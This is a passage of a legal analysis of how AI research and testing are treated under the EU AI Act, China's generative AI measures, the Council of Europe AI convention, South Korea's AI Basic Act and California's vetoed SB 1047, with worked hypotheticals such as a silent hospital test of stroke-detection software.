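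The developer first applies to the authority to join the sandbox. Under rules that the Commission has to adopt, the authority must answer within three months and normally cannot charge small companies for access. The developer and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the project's aims, methods, conditions and timetable. If the project includes real-world testing, they must also agree on specific safeguards. The authority can suspend the work if it finds a serious risk that the developer cannot reduce. When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the developer can use as evidence when seeking approval for the product.

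Much of the work done in a regulatory sandbox would fall under the Article 2(8) exclusion anyway, but a developer can still benefit from applying to join one. The regulator gives advice, and a developer who follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaching the AI Act. The developer remains liable for any damage to other people.

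Article 59 also allows developers in a sandbox to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if the system serves a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as disease detection and diagnosis. The developer must need the data to meet the Act's high-risk requirements and must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. The developer must also keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards, and the processing must not lead to decisions about the people concerned.

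The law firm Taylor Wessing warns that taking part in a sandbox can be complex and challenging for providers. Even if entry is free, this may deter a small research group more than a company with a compliance department.

### Testing outside a sandbox

The other route, under Articles 60 and 61, is closer to the approval process for a clinical trial. The main steps are as follows.

1. **Plan.** The developer writes a testing plan and sends it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It covers the objectives, methods, place, duration and population of the test, and how the developer will monitor it.
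2. **Approval.** The authority has 30 days to answer. If it does not reply, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law does not allow silent approval.
3. **Registration.** The developer enters the test in an EU database and gets an identification number for it. Tests in policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.
4. **Agreement with partners.** If a hospital, employer or other organisation will use the system during the test, the developer must give it instructions and sign an agreement on who is responsible for what.
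5. **Consent.** Participants must agree beforehand, after learning the purpose, conditions and expected length of the test. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data.
6. **Supervision.** Qualified people must oversee the test, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.
7. **Time limit.** The test may last six months at most. The developer can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why.

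Developers from outside the EU need a legal representative there. The authority can inspect without warning. Developers must report any serious incident and either reduce the risk at once or suspend the test. Ethics review still applies where EU or national law requires it.

Medical researchers must get consent, because the only exception is for law enforcement, where asking people might make the test impossible. A test run without consent must not harm the people in it, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

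Unlike the sandbox, Article 60 does not protect developers from fines. Its advantage is speed. A developer may be able to start testing after 30 days, while a sandbox applicant can take three months to agree a plan with the authority.

### A silent test in a hospital

Suppose a company has built software to detect strokes on brain scans and alert doctors. For four months, a hospital sends every new scan to the software. The software records a diagnosis, which the company later compares with the radiologists' report. Doctors don't see the software's diagnoses, so no patient's treatment changes.

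Meszaros and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a system in a hospital room silently captures conversations, diagnoses and patient data and sends them to a laboratory. They conclude that whether this counts as real-world testing depends on the intended purpose the provider has specified for the system. The stroke software is meant for diagnosis, and the company is testing how well it diagnoses real patients in a working hospital. Hiding the results from doctors does not change what the company is testing. The project may therefore count as real-world testing, even though it looks like ordinary development.

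Meszaros and colleagues say that a test in which no doctor sees the alerts "may" qualify as real-world testing. Theirs is the safer reading, because the definition concerns testing a system for its intended purpose, and a developer can do that without letting anyone act on the results. There is still a decent argument against it. "Intended purpose" includes the context and conditions of use, and the software's purpose is to help doctors decide what to do, so if no doctor sees an alert, nobody has used it for that purpose. The rule that people must be able to disregard the system's output also suggests that lawmakers were thinking of tests that could affect someone.

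If Article 60 applies, the company needs an approved plan and the prior consent of participants. Many stroke patients arrive confused or unconscious and cannot consent. Leaving them out would remove some of the most serious cases and make the software's measured accuracy less useful. The company could argue that having software read their scans does not make patients participants in the test, so their consent is not required. That argument is risky, because the test could not run without their data.

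A sandbox might suit this project better. The consent rules in Article 61 are written for tests under Article 60, while in a sandbox the authority and the developer agree on the safeguards. A silent test also fits Article 59's conditions unusually well, since it reuses scans taken for treatment and does not lead to decisions about the patients. The authority could still require consent, and data protection law and medical law would apply in either case.

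Now suppose the company only wants to know whether the scans reach its server complete and whether the hospital's computers can run the software. Neither check tests how well the software finds strokes. Meszaros and colleagues think such work may remain in the development phase, so Article 2(8) would still exclude it. But the company has to keep to that aim. If the software also records diagnoses and an engineer later calculates how many were correct, the project has become a test of the diagnostic system.

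Meszaros and colleagues put robustness to noise in the same category as hardware and data transfer, but its place there is more doubtful. Checking whether a microphone works in a noisy ward is a hardware test, but checking whether diagnoses remain reliable when the scans are blurred tests the system itself. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are meant to ensure robustness, among other things.

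Where the software runs may also matter. If the hospital gives the company last year's scans and the company analyses them in its laboratory, that is ordinary development on real data. A live feed to the same laboratory is harder to classify. Sending each day's scans in a single overnight batch would change only the delay, and the Act does not specify how much delay turns a live test into laboratory work. Meszaros and colleagues argue that a device in a hospital room is operating outside the laboratory even if all its predictions stay inside.

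If doctors start to rely on the alerts, the development-phase exclusion no longer applies. Doctors may rely on them within an approved real-world test, or after the provider has met the requirements for putting the system into service. If university scientists had instead built the software solely to study strokes, they might be able to run the same silent test under Article 2(6), because the exception for real-world testing limits only Article 2(8). The legal treatment of the same test could therefore depend on why the developers built the software.

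### Ways around the testing rules

Meszaros and colleagues also imagine three ways a developer might try to evade the testing rules. It could claim to work in a simulation while feeding in small amounts of live data. It could split a diagnostic product into three systems and seek approval to test only the one that prepares the images. The two that make diagnoses would officially stay in the laboratory but learn from the results. Or a Belgian company could train a model on data collected in Belgium and hire an Indian company to test it on patients in India.

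Meszaros and colleagues think these schemes are unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU wherever the developer is based. That is a good answer to the first two schemes, but it is much less convincing for the third if the patients are all in India and nobody uses the test results in Europe. The company might then lawfully avoid the AI Act's testing rules, leaving the patients with only the protection of Indian law. These cases are hypothetical, and Meszaros and colleagues do not report that any company has tried them.

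### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. They were postponed to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products because, according to the recitals, there were delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

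A company that has lawfully released at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model, largely free of the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The rule gives companies a reason to release a product before the relevant date when they might otherwise have kept testing it.

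Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 60's testing rules apply. Developers can use this procedure to test a high-risk system before most of the requirements that the test is supposed to check become binding.

The Omnibus also widened Article 60. The procedure originally covered only the list of sensitive uses, but it now also covers the products in Section A of the Act's first annex, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows. That section includes medical devices, so the company with the stroke software can now use Article 60. It must still follow any separate rules on testing medical devices.

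Products in Section B, including cars and aircraft, mostly follow their own safety laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group and left medical devices in Section A. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products. A country that does so must adopt its own framework and notify the Commission, and the developer must agree a testing plan with the authority. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, including consent and the time limit. It does not have to require that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because some actions, such as a car braking, cannot be undone.

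The rules for medical devices may change further. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit overlapping duties. This could reduce what the provider of a diagnostic system has to do after release. It would not affect the definition of real-world testing, which the Omnibus did not change, so the status of the silent hospital test remains uncertain.

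The public will be able to follow sandboxes more easily than individual tests outside them. The AI Office must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, and national authorities must publish annual reports on them, in full or in summary. Under Article 71(4), database entries about tests outside sandboxes are open only to the authorities and the Commission unless the developer agrees to publish them.

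## Research under Chinese, Council of Europe and South Korean law, 2023–2026

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer may leave the development phase by using its own finished system, even if it sells nothing. China's rules on generative AI instead depend on whether the public gets a service. A Council of Europe treaty takes account of whether a test could harm people's rights, and South Korea's AI Basic Act puts its main duties on businesses that provide AI.

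### China: no duties without a public service

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in July 2023, regulate services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in China. For example, providers must train their models on data from lawful sources, and services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment.

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that "research, develop, and use" generative AI but do not offer it to the public (ETO's translation, from a Georgetown University project that archives AI laws). Because it covers use, the exclusion is much broader than an ordinary research exemption. A bank whose employees draft letters with its own language model is outside the Measures, even though it is not doing research. The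 Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) describes the article as excluding both research and internal applications.

The translations differ on whether the exclusion depends on the organization or the activity, which could matter to large companies. ETO's version applies to bodies that "have not provided" generative AI services to the public. Under a literal reading, a company with a public chatbot would lose the exclusion for everything else it does, including experiments on unreleased models. The version in Digital Policy Alert's *China* excludes research, development and application of AI "not provided to the public", so the company could still rely on it for those experiments. The second reading makes more sense because the Measures only cover the use of generative AI to serve the public, so the exclusion mostly confirms what the rest of Article 2 already implies.

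As under the AI Act, a company that plans a public launch gains less from the exclusion, because it must be able to show at launch that its training data came from lawful sources.

The Measures do not define "the public". A laboratory that lets ten colleagues try its model is clearly not serving the public, but a university that opens a chatbot to 40,000 students might be. A company in Shenzhen that offers its chatbot only to customers in Brazil appears to be outside the Measures, since they cover services offered to the public in China.

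The exclusion applies regardless of a model's size or capability. A developer could train the most powerful model in the country, use it every day for commercial work and have no duties under the Measures. This is reasonable if the main worry is what the public will read and see, but it does not address dangers that arise inside the company, such as theft of the model.

### The Council of Europe: tests that could harm rights

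The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more member states. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. As a treaty, the convention binds the states that join it and leaves them to regulate laboratories.

Article 3(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities have the potential to interfere with "human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The "and" is very unlikely to be meant to require a threat to all three, since that would exempt almost any test that harmed only a few individuals. The explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) uses "or" when discussing which systems the convention concerns. The report can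 help readers understand the text, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

The AI Act's exception for real-world testing depends mainly on where a test takes place and whether it tests the system for its intended purpose, while the convention's exception depends on how the test could affect people. The same test can therefore be exempt under one and not the other.

Suppose engineers test safety software for a city's water supply. For a month, it reads live data from the pumps and records when it would have raised an alarm, but cannot control anything. This could count as real-world testing of a high-risk system under the AI Act, with the formalities that requires. It would probably remain exempt research under the Council of Europe convention, because the recordings seem unlikely to affect anyone's rights.

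Suppose a laboratory team uses real accounts to test whether an unreleased model can identify anonymous critics of a government from their posts. The AI Act's development-phase exclusion would normally cover the experiment because it takes place in a laboratory. The convention's exclusion probably would not, because identifying the critics could interfere with their privacy and freedom of expression even if the team never published their names.

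Whether the convention covers the silent test of stroke software in a hospital is less clear. The test changes nobody's treatment, but the software processes patients' scans, and the convention protects privacy. The answer might depend on how well the company protected the scans, which doesn't determine whether the AI Act's testing rules apply.

A harm-based exception fits the purpose of regulation better, because it exempts harmless fieldwork but not dangerous laboratory work. But someone must predict the harm before the test begins, and the developer will usually be the first to judge. A careless developer may see no danger and conclude that it is exempt. It is easier to check whether software is running in a hospital ward, although the AI Act leaves some doubt about what counts as a laboratory.

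The AI Act sets out the steps, deadline and consent rules for developers who need approval under Article 60. The Council of Europe convention gives governments general duties, such as making sure that someone assesses risks and that victims have remedies, but it does not set out a procedure for laboratories to follow.

The convention still has some bearing on research that qualifies for the exclusion. Governments should, where appropriate, exchange information about significant risks that have arisen in research. As under the AI Act, systems that come out of exempt research must in principle comply once they are available for use, "including in regard to their design and development", according to the explanatory report.

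The convention may also affect public universities more directly than private laboratories. States must apply it to AI work by public authorities, which the explanatory report defines to include public-law bodies of any kind, even independent ones. Many state universities would fit that description. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones. Norway has chosen to apply the principles to private actors and Ukraine to take other measures, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

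### The convention's status

The convention is not yet in force. In September 2026 the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Japan and Canada. Only the EU has ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026.

The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. EU countries are unlikely to ratify separately, because the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) takes the position that only the Union should become a party. The three member states will therefore probably have to come from outside the EU, and candidates include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. Even if four more signatories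 had ratified at the start of December 2026, the convention would not have applied before April 2027.

The convention's entry into force would change little for laboratories in the EU, because under the same decision the EU will implement it exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law. The convention, however, has no equivalent of the AI Act's scientific-use exclusion once a system is available for use. The AI Act also exempts laboratory tests whether or not they could harm anyone. Data protection law would cover part of this gap, as it would for the experiment on anonymous critics, but it was not written as a general safeguard for AI research.

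### South Korea: duties for businesses that provide AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), an overview by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the Act's rules apply to AI businesses when they provide generative, "high-impact" or "high-performance" AI. A university laboratory that does not provide AI to anyone therefore needs no research exemption to avoid most of these rules.

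High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. The partial translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists uses such as assessing pupils in schools, judging job applicants, and the "development and use of medical devices". A university group could study automatic marking without providing anything, but if it supplied the software to secondary schools, it might count as a provider of high-impact AI. Because the list includes developing medical devices, a company that sells AI for designing them may also be providing high-impact AI, even if its only customers are scientists.

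South Korea requires developers of high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life cycle, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute, the same as in California and New York. In Korea, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's fundamental rights, according to Digital Today, a Korean news outlet.

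The compute condition alone excludes models far larger than a typical academic one. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold. But a small model can still be generative or high-impact. If a university counts as an AI business and offers a modest chatbot to the public, it could have to tell users that they are dealing with AI and label the chatbot's output.

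The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year, which covers fact-finding investigations as well as fines, according to the journalist Choonsik Yoo (2026). It applies equally to everyone the Act regulates, including universities, and leaves their duties in place. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the science ministry had rejected calls to suspend those duties. A university that provides a regulated system now should already comply, although it is unlikely to face a fine before 22 January 2027.

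### Two models under the three laws

Suppose a university trains a language model that only the research team uses, and only in experiments on the model itself. A company trains a much larger one, using more than 10^26 operations, and gives access only to its own staff, who use it to write code, analyse data and prepare business plans. The table assumes that each law applies where the developer is based and that the convention is in force.

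| Law | University model in the laboratory | Company model used by staff |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Excluded | Excluded |
| Council of Europe convention | Excluded, unless testing could interfere with rights | Probably covered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably no duties | Probably no duties, but less certain |

Of the three, only the convention might require the university to consider the content of its experiments. The exclusion applies if the team asks the model to solve equations, but it may not apply if the team uses real customers' records to test how well the model can infer people's religion from their shopping, even though the university has not released the model.

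Under the convention, it is unclear whether a model that only the company's staff can use has been "made available for use". The explanatory report lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as a separate stage from deployment, and the word "supply" suggests that someone outside the company has to receive the system. But another article of the convention mentions testing systems before making them available for "first use", and the employees are already using this one. A bigger problem for the company is that the exclusion covers research and development regarding AI systems, and writing a business plan with a finished model is neither. Using the model to help design its successor would be a harder case, because that is research on AI, but on a different system.

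In Korea, the company's defence is that it does not provide the model to anyone, which fits Shin & Kim's account of when the rules apply. The counterargument is that the safety duties for high-performance AI apply throughout the life cycle, including before anyone outside the company has access. But a duty can cover a system's whole life and still apply only to businesses that provide it, so the company probably has the better case.

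If the company starts using the model to reject job applicants, the model affects people outside the company. The Chinese exclusion still seems to apply, because the applicants are not receiving a generative AI service. In Korea, assessing applicants is a high-impact use, but a company that uses its own model and does not supply it to others may still avoid a provider's duties. Under the convention, rejecting real applicants is no longer research and development, and the state would have to address the risk of discrimination.

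## California's SB 1047: thresholds in place of a research exemption, 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have put duties on AI developers before they trained their largest models, even if they never offered those models to anyone. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The Legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

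The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The bill had no research exemption. Wiener relied instead on thresholds high enough to cover only a few very large developers.

### Which models the bill covered

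The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed duties on a developer only if it trained a "covered model". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

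Developers would have had to calculate these costs at the average market price of cloud computing when training started. Salaries would not have counted. A university that received free computing time from a sponsor would still have had to value it at that price.

The bill originally had no cost condition. In March 2024, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it covered models above 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics feared many models would soon pass 10^26 operations and that the performance clause would gradually cover smaller ones. Wiener removed the clause and added the $100 million condition. "We're not looking to cover startups," he told a town hall meeting, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Brookings' *Misrepresentations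 of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains the cost condition by noting that smaller companies might one day be able to afford 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. The same could happen to universities.

The two conditions for a new model coincide when 10^18 operations cost $1. If the price fell to 25 cents, 10^26 operations would cost $25 million, and a developer could use up to 4 × 10^26 without being covered. The cost condition would therefore have raised the real threshold as computing became cheaper. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the change "severely weakens" the bill. A cheap model could now fall outside the bill even if it was as capable as the expensive ones.

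The bill also required the Government Operations Agency to update the two computing-power thresholds by January 2027 and every year after. A new Board of Frontier Models, whose nine members would include two academics and someone from the open-source community, had to approve the changes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the thresholds might need to change because models the size of the most advanced ones in June 2024, which used about a tenth of the threshold, might one day become dangerous. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also turn out to be harmless.

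The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation. A new model that cost less than $100 million to train would therefore have stayed outside the bill, however far the agency lowered the computing-power threshold. This would have given universities protection that no regulator could remove but, as the Assembly committee acknowledged, the Legislature might have had to pass another law if cheap models became dangerous.

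### No exemption for universities

A private university such as Stanford would have had the same duties as OpenAI if it had trained a covered model. The position of public universities was less clear, because the bill defined a developer as a "person" and limited that term to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. The University of California, Berkeley, is a state institution and so arguably was not a person in this sense, but the University of California is legally a corporation, and the definition listed corporations. If public universities were outside the bill, it was because they are part of government, not because they do research.

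Some of the most important duties applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with any necessary redactions, and make senior staff responsible for ensuring it was followed. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test whether the model could cause critical harm.

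Under the EU AI Act's development-phase exclusion, a company that trained an enormous model as an experiment and deleted it a week later would have no duties under the Act. SB 1047 would have required the same company to have a safety protocol and a shutdown procedure before the experiment started. The company would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

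The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters, with no exemption for scientific customers. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model.

Earlier drafts did have an exemption based on a model's capabilities. A developer could avoid most of the duties by giving reasonable assurance, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called this a catch-22 because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Chamber exaggerated when it claimed that the rule would stop developers from training frontier models altogether. Under the March version, a developer unable to give this assurance could still train the model with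 safeguards in place, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. But the Assembly committee agreed that the test came too early. Its June amendments removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to assess the risks.

### Training and evaluation as a partial carve-out

Before a developer used or released a covered model, the bill also required it to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

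These duties did not apply to uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, or to uses needed to comply with the law. Without this carve-out, a developer could not have run the model to find out whether it was dangerous. The carve-out was the final bill's closest equivalent to a research exemption, but it covered only some kinds of research.

Suppose a laboratory has just finished training a covered model. Its safety team tests the model's knowledge by asking it for help making a pathogen. This is evaluation, so the further duties do not apply yet. The laboratory's chemists then want to use the model to design a battery material. That is scientific research, but it does not evaluate the model, so the laboratory would first have to complete the risk assessment. The same requirement would probably apply if engineers wanted to use the model to write code for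 its successor, because the carve-out covered only training and evaluating the covered model itself.

Some research on the model would have been hard to classify. Testing whether it conceals information looks like evaluation. A linguist's study of how it represents grammar is less clearly evaluation, although a developer could argue that any study of a model's abilities counts.

The carve-out therefore differed from the EU's scientific-use exclusion, which could cover the battery research if the model had a purely scientific purpose. Under SB 1047, the reason for building a model was irrelevant. The bill also clearly covered a developer's internal use. The March version had regulated "commercial, public, or widespread use", which might have left out experiments by a small team inside a company.

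The bill placed all these duties on the developer, so a university chemist who paid for access to a covered model or downloaded it would have had none.

### The dispute over open models and universities

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and co-director of its Human-Centered AI Institute, became the bill's best-known academic critic. In a *Fortune* commentary on 6 August 2024, she predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. She acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold. Her main concern was open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. University researchers and students depend on these models and would have less to study if the bill made developers afraid to publish them.

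CalChamber (2024), the Chamber of Commerce's news service, quotes a similar warning from faculty, postdocs and students at seven University of California campuses, and from postdocs and students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. They said the bill would discourage open releases and that its carve-outs for open-weight models were insufficient. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open-source AI, wrote to Wiener asking for changes to protect the open-source community.

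Supporters mostly replied by pointing to the thresholds. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) stressed that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million, out of reach for "all but the largest startups". Brookings likewise called the idea that the bill directly applied to academics a misrepresentation. Both were right about the direct effect, but Li had already conceded that academic models were too small, and her worry about access to other people's models remained unanswered.

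Part of that worry concerned the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch". Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control. Wiener had said much the same at his town hall. But Brookings found that the text had been ambiguous when Li was writing. It limited the requirement to copies, modified or not, that the developer controlled, but also mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. Li's objection therefore had some basis in early August, until the final amendments resolved the ambiguity by the end of the month.

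Her point about responsibility for misuse was stronger. Suppose a professor fine-tunes an open model with a trillion parameters on 100 million tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10^20 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the fine-tuning threshold. The professor would not have become a developer under the bill, but the company that released the model would still have had to take reasonable care to guard against harm that people could do with lightly modified copies.

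The Assembly committee doubted whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety under these conditions. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while the company's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth of that amount, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Brookings adds that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company about to publish a very capable model would have had to assume that someone would remove its safeguards. The high fine-tuning threshold that protected the professor therefore also gave the company a reason not to publish the model.

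It is hard to judge how much this would have reduced open releases, because neither side had evidence of how many releases companies would cancel, and the bill was vetoed. The final bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. It covered only critical harms that the model caused or "materially enabled", and excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Brookings argues that the bill would have deterred releases only where existing negligence law did not already require the same care. A developer whose tests found no dangerous capabilities would have had little to fear. If the leading models of June 2024 were as far below the threshold as the Assembly committee thought, researchers could have kept using every open model they already had, and risked missing only later, more capable ones.

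Li also argued that the bill would cover academia if public investment later let universities train much larger models. That was correct, at least for private universities, but it is a weaker objection. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a university trains it, and a university with $100 million for one training run could probably afford an auditor.

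### What the amendments changed

Wiener made another round of amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describes them from the perspective of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Several were meant to reassure people who work with open models:

- The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning entered the bill, and no agency could change it.
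- Someone who modified an open model would count only their own fine-tuning, even if other people had already trained it further.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance".
- Developers had to record their specific tests before using or releasing a model, and no longer had to specify them before training.

The first two changes helped researchers who modified other people's models, but they left the original developer responsible for cheap modifications. The change to "reasonable care" helped the original developer somewhat, because courts have long experience with that standard, but developers still had an incentive to keep the most capable models closed. The amendments therefore addressed the direct burden on academics more fully than the indirect one.

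The change to testing allowed for the unpredictability of research. Calvin explains that testing can be iterative, so developers may not know in advance which tests they will need. The bill still required them to describe a testing procedure before training, but let them work out the details as they learned about the model.

Wiener also deleted a rule that required cloud companies and developers to publish uniform prices. Cloud companies therefore no longer needed the exception in earlier drafts that let them give free or discounted access to academic institutions and for non-commercial research.

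### CalCompute

In return, the bill offered academics CalCompute, a planned publicly owned cloud computing service that would give researchers and start-ups cheaper access to the computing power they need to train and study AI models. The amendments placed it within the University of California as far as possible. It would have had its own staff to run the machines and help people use them.

The final bill created a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute and estimate its cost, but did not order anyone to build it. Members were to come from groups including universities, national laboratories and labour organisations. The consortium's report was due by January 2026, and even this part of the bill would have taken effect only if the Legislature funded it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* reproduces a letter in which a coalition of opponents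 complained that lawmakers had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study". That was close to the truth. After the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described the bill as having "established CalCompute", which overstated what the text guaranteed.

The idea of CalCompute was less controversial than the rest of the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, supported it in the same letter in which she urged the Legislature to set the bill aside. It was also the kind of public investment that Li wanted. If CalCompute had grown large enough for a private university to train a covered model on it, that university would have become a developer under the bill.

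### The veto and size as a proxy for danger

Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the simplest functions of a large system. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to regulate alone, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

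Newsom was right that size is an imperfect measure. A fairly small model trained on genetic sequences could help someone design a dangerous virus, while a large general-purpose model might pose no such risk. SB 1047 could not have covered the small model, because the agency had no power to lower the $100 million condition. Wiener had added to the gap Newsom criticised by removing the performance clause to satisfy earlier critics. That clause would have caught some cheaper models, though probably not specialised ones that do poorly on general benchmarks.

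But this is an argument for adding rules on dangerous small models. It does not show that large ones should be free of duties.

Newsom's preference for focusing on how people use AI suits harms such as unfair hiring or a wrong diagnosis, where an employer or hospital can be held responsible, better than it suits catastrophic misuse. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, which supported the bill, pointed out at Wiener's town hall that using a model to commit mass murder is already illegal, and that this will not stop a terrorist organisation. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that nobody can enforce restrictions on use once a developer has built an unsafe system. That overstates the problem for models a company runs on its own servers, because the company can monitor users and cut them off, but the argument is much more convincing for models that anyone can download.

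The complaint about simple functions was also overstated. One protocol would have covered all of a model's functions, such as summarising emails and answering questions about chemistry, and it would have dealt only with critical harms.

Developers can apply a size threshold before training because they can estimate a run's operations and cost in advance, an advantage the veto message did not discuss. They cannot reliably predict what the model will be able to do, which is why the abandoned exemption for harmless models had failed. A law that requires precautions before training needs a criterion that developers can apply at that point, and computing power is one of the few available. Lawmakers can still use it only as a first filter and let later tests determine how many safeguards a model needs, as SB 1047 roughly did.

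The approach Newsom preferred could have been worse for universities than SB 1047's thresholds, which left out academic groups without making them prove that their work was scientific. Rules for small specialised models, or for systems that use sensitive data, would have been much more likely to affect the models of proteins and medical images that university laboratories build. Lawmakers would then have needed an explicit research exemption and, like the EU, would have had difficulty deciding what counts as research.

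A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, which drew on a working group the governor had convened. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill kept a very high computing-power threshold but reserved the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

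## Publishing a research model under the EU's general-purpose AI rules, 2025–2026

The EU also uses computing power to decide which models to regulate. Its lowest threshold is a thousandth of the one in SB 1047, and a large university project can exceed it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have applied since 2 August 2025, so universities need to know whether uploading a model alongside a paper counts as placing it on the market.

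### The research exception in the definition

Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of GPAI models those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model at this stage is therefore not legally a GPAI model, even if it is as capable as the best commercial ones. The exception is not limited to scientific research, so it covers company prototypes as well as academic experiments until they are released.

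Recital 97 adds the condition, absent from the article, that research, development and prototyping must be the model's "sole purpose" before release. Wernick and Meding read the same words narrowly in the exclusion for purely scientific AI, so they question how prototyping could ever meet this condition. But the recital lists the three activities together, so a developer who builds a prototype to sell the finished model later still seems to qualify. The condition matters more for a company that already uses its unreleased model in its business.

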